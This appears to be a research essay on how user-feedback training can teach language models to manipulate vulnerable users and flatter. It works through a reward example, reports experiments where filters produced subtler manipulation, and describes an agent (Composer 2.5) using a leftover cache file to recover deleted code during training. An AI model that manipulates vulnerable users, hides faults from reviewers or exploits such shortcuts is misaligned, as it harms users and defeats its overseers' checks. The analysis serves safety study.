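A model can learn to manipulate vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users, as long as it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose manipulation earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 from manipulating, so it learns not to. A model that can tell them apart can earn the +1 and avoid the −1 by manipulating only vulnerable users. Feedback from the other 98% teaches it to be honest with people like them, but doesn't discourage it from manipulating the vulnerable.

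Averages would hardly reveal the problem. If the vulnerable 2% went from approving half the answers to approving all of them, the overall approval rate would rise by one percentage point, and a company comparing two versions would count this as a small improvement. Testers who are hard to manipulate would see nothing wrong.

One proposal is to weight users' feedback. If some people praise everything, the system can subtract each person's average mark from their individual marks, so that constant praise has no effect. This doesn't solve the problem of vulnerable users. Someone who approves of manipulative answers more often than honest ones still gives the manipulative answers a positive score after the subtraction. Counting their feedback at a tenth of the usual weight cuts that score to a tenth but doesn't make it negative. The lower weight would help mainly if training also penalised departures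 from the original model, as SLIFT does, because the remaining reward might then be too weak to change the model's behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tested two other remedies, mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using language models as judges to filter out problematic answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Penalising only the faults a reviewer can see may teach a model to hide them. The users were simulated and had built-in weaknesses, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in real products. They are still a good reason not to rely on a filter alone.

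### Whether reasons make feedback safer

A thumbs-down alone can mean that an answer was false, rude, too long, or true but unwelcome. A model trained on such ratings learns whatever earns more good ones, and pleasing people is one way to earn them. A reply such as "The function you cite was removed in version 3" is much less ambiguous. The model can check the claim, and a training method that updates only what the objection affects can leave the model's general manner unchanged.

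However, Kim and Khashabi found that models were more easily persuaded when a user's rebuttal contained detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. A long, confident and mistaken explanation may therefore do more damage than a thumbs-down. A model can also learn more about a person from her written objections, including how easily she is impressed, and it would need this information to treat her differently.

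Cursor trains on reasons without taking them from users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* addresses the problem of finding one bad step in a long task from a single final score. If the agent once calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on, the error barely affects the final score. Cursor therefore puts a short hint at that point in the record, such as a reminder of the available tools. The model then learns from its own reaction to the hint, as in SDPO, but only for that turn. The ordinary reward still covers the whole task.

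Since Cursor writes the hints, the agent can't get better hints by pleasing people, and people's mistaken complaints don't enter the training. But the hints cover only faults that Cursor knows how to describe, and they don't prevent other shortcuts. During the same training, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to recover part of a function that had been deleted for the exercise. In the post, Cursor doesn't report how much the hints contributed to the final model.

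OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, Cursor's posts and the experiments by Williams and colleagues don't directly compare reasons with bare marks. Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared feedback with different amounts of content, but they measured answer quality, not flattery or manipulation. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same users' replies, once with the full text and once with only a plus or minus, and then count how often each version flattered, gave up correct answers or singled out vulnerable users. The version trained on text would probably flatter less, but it might well give up correct answers more often unless something outside the conversation checked the users' reasons first.
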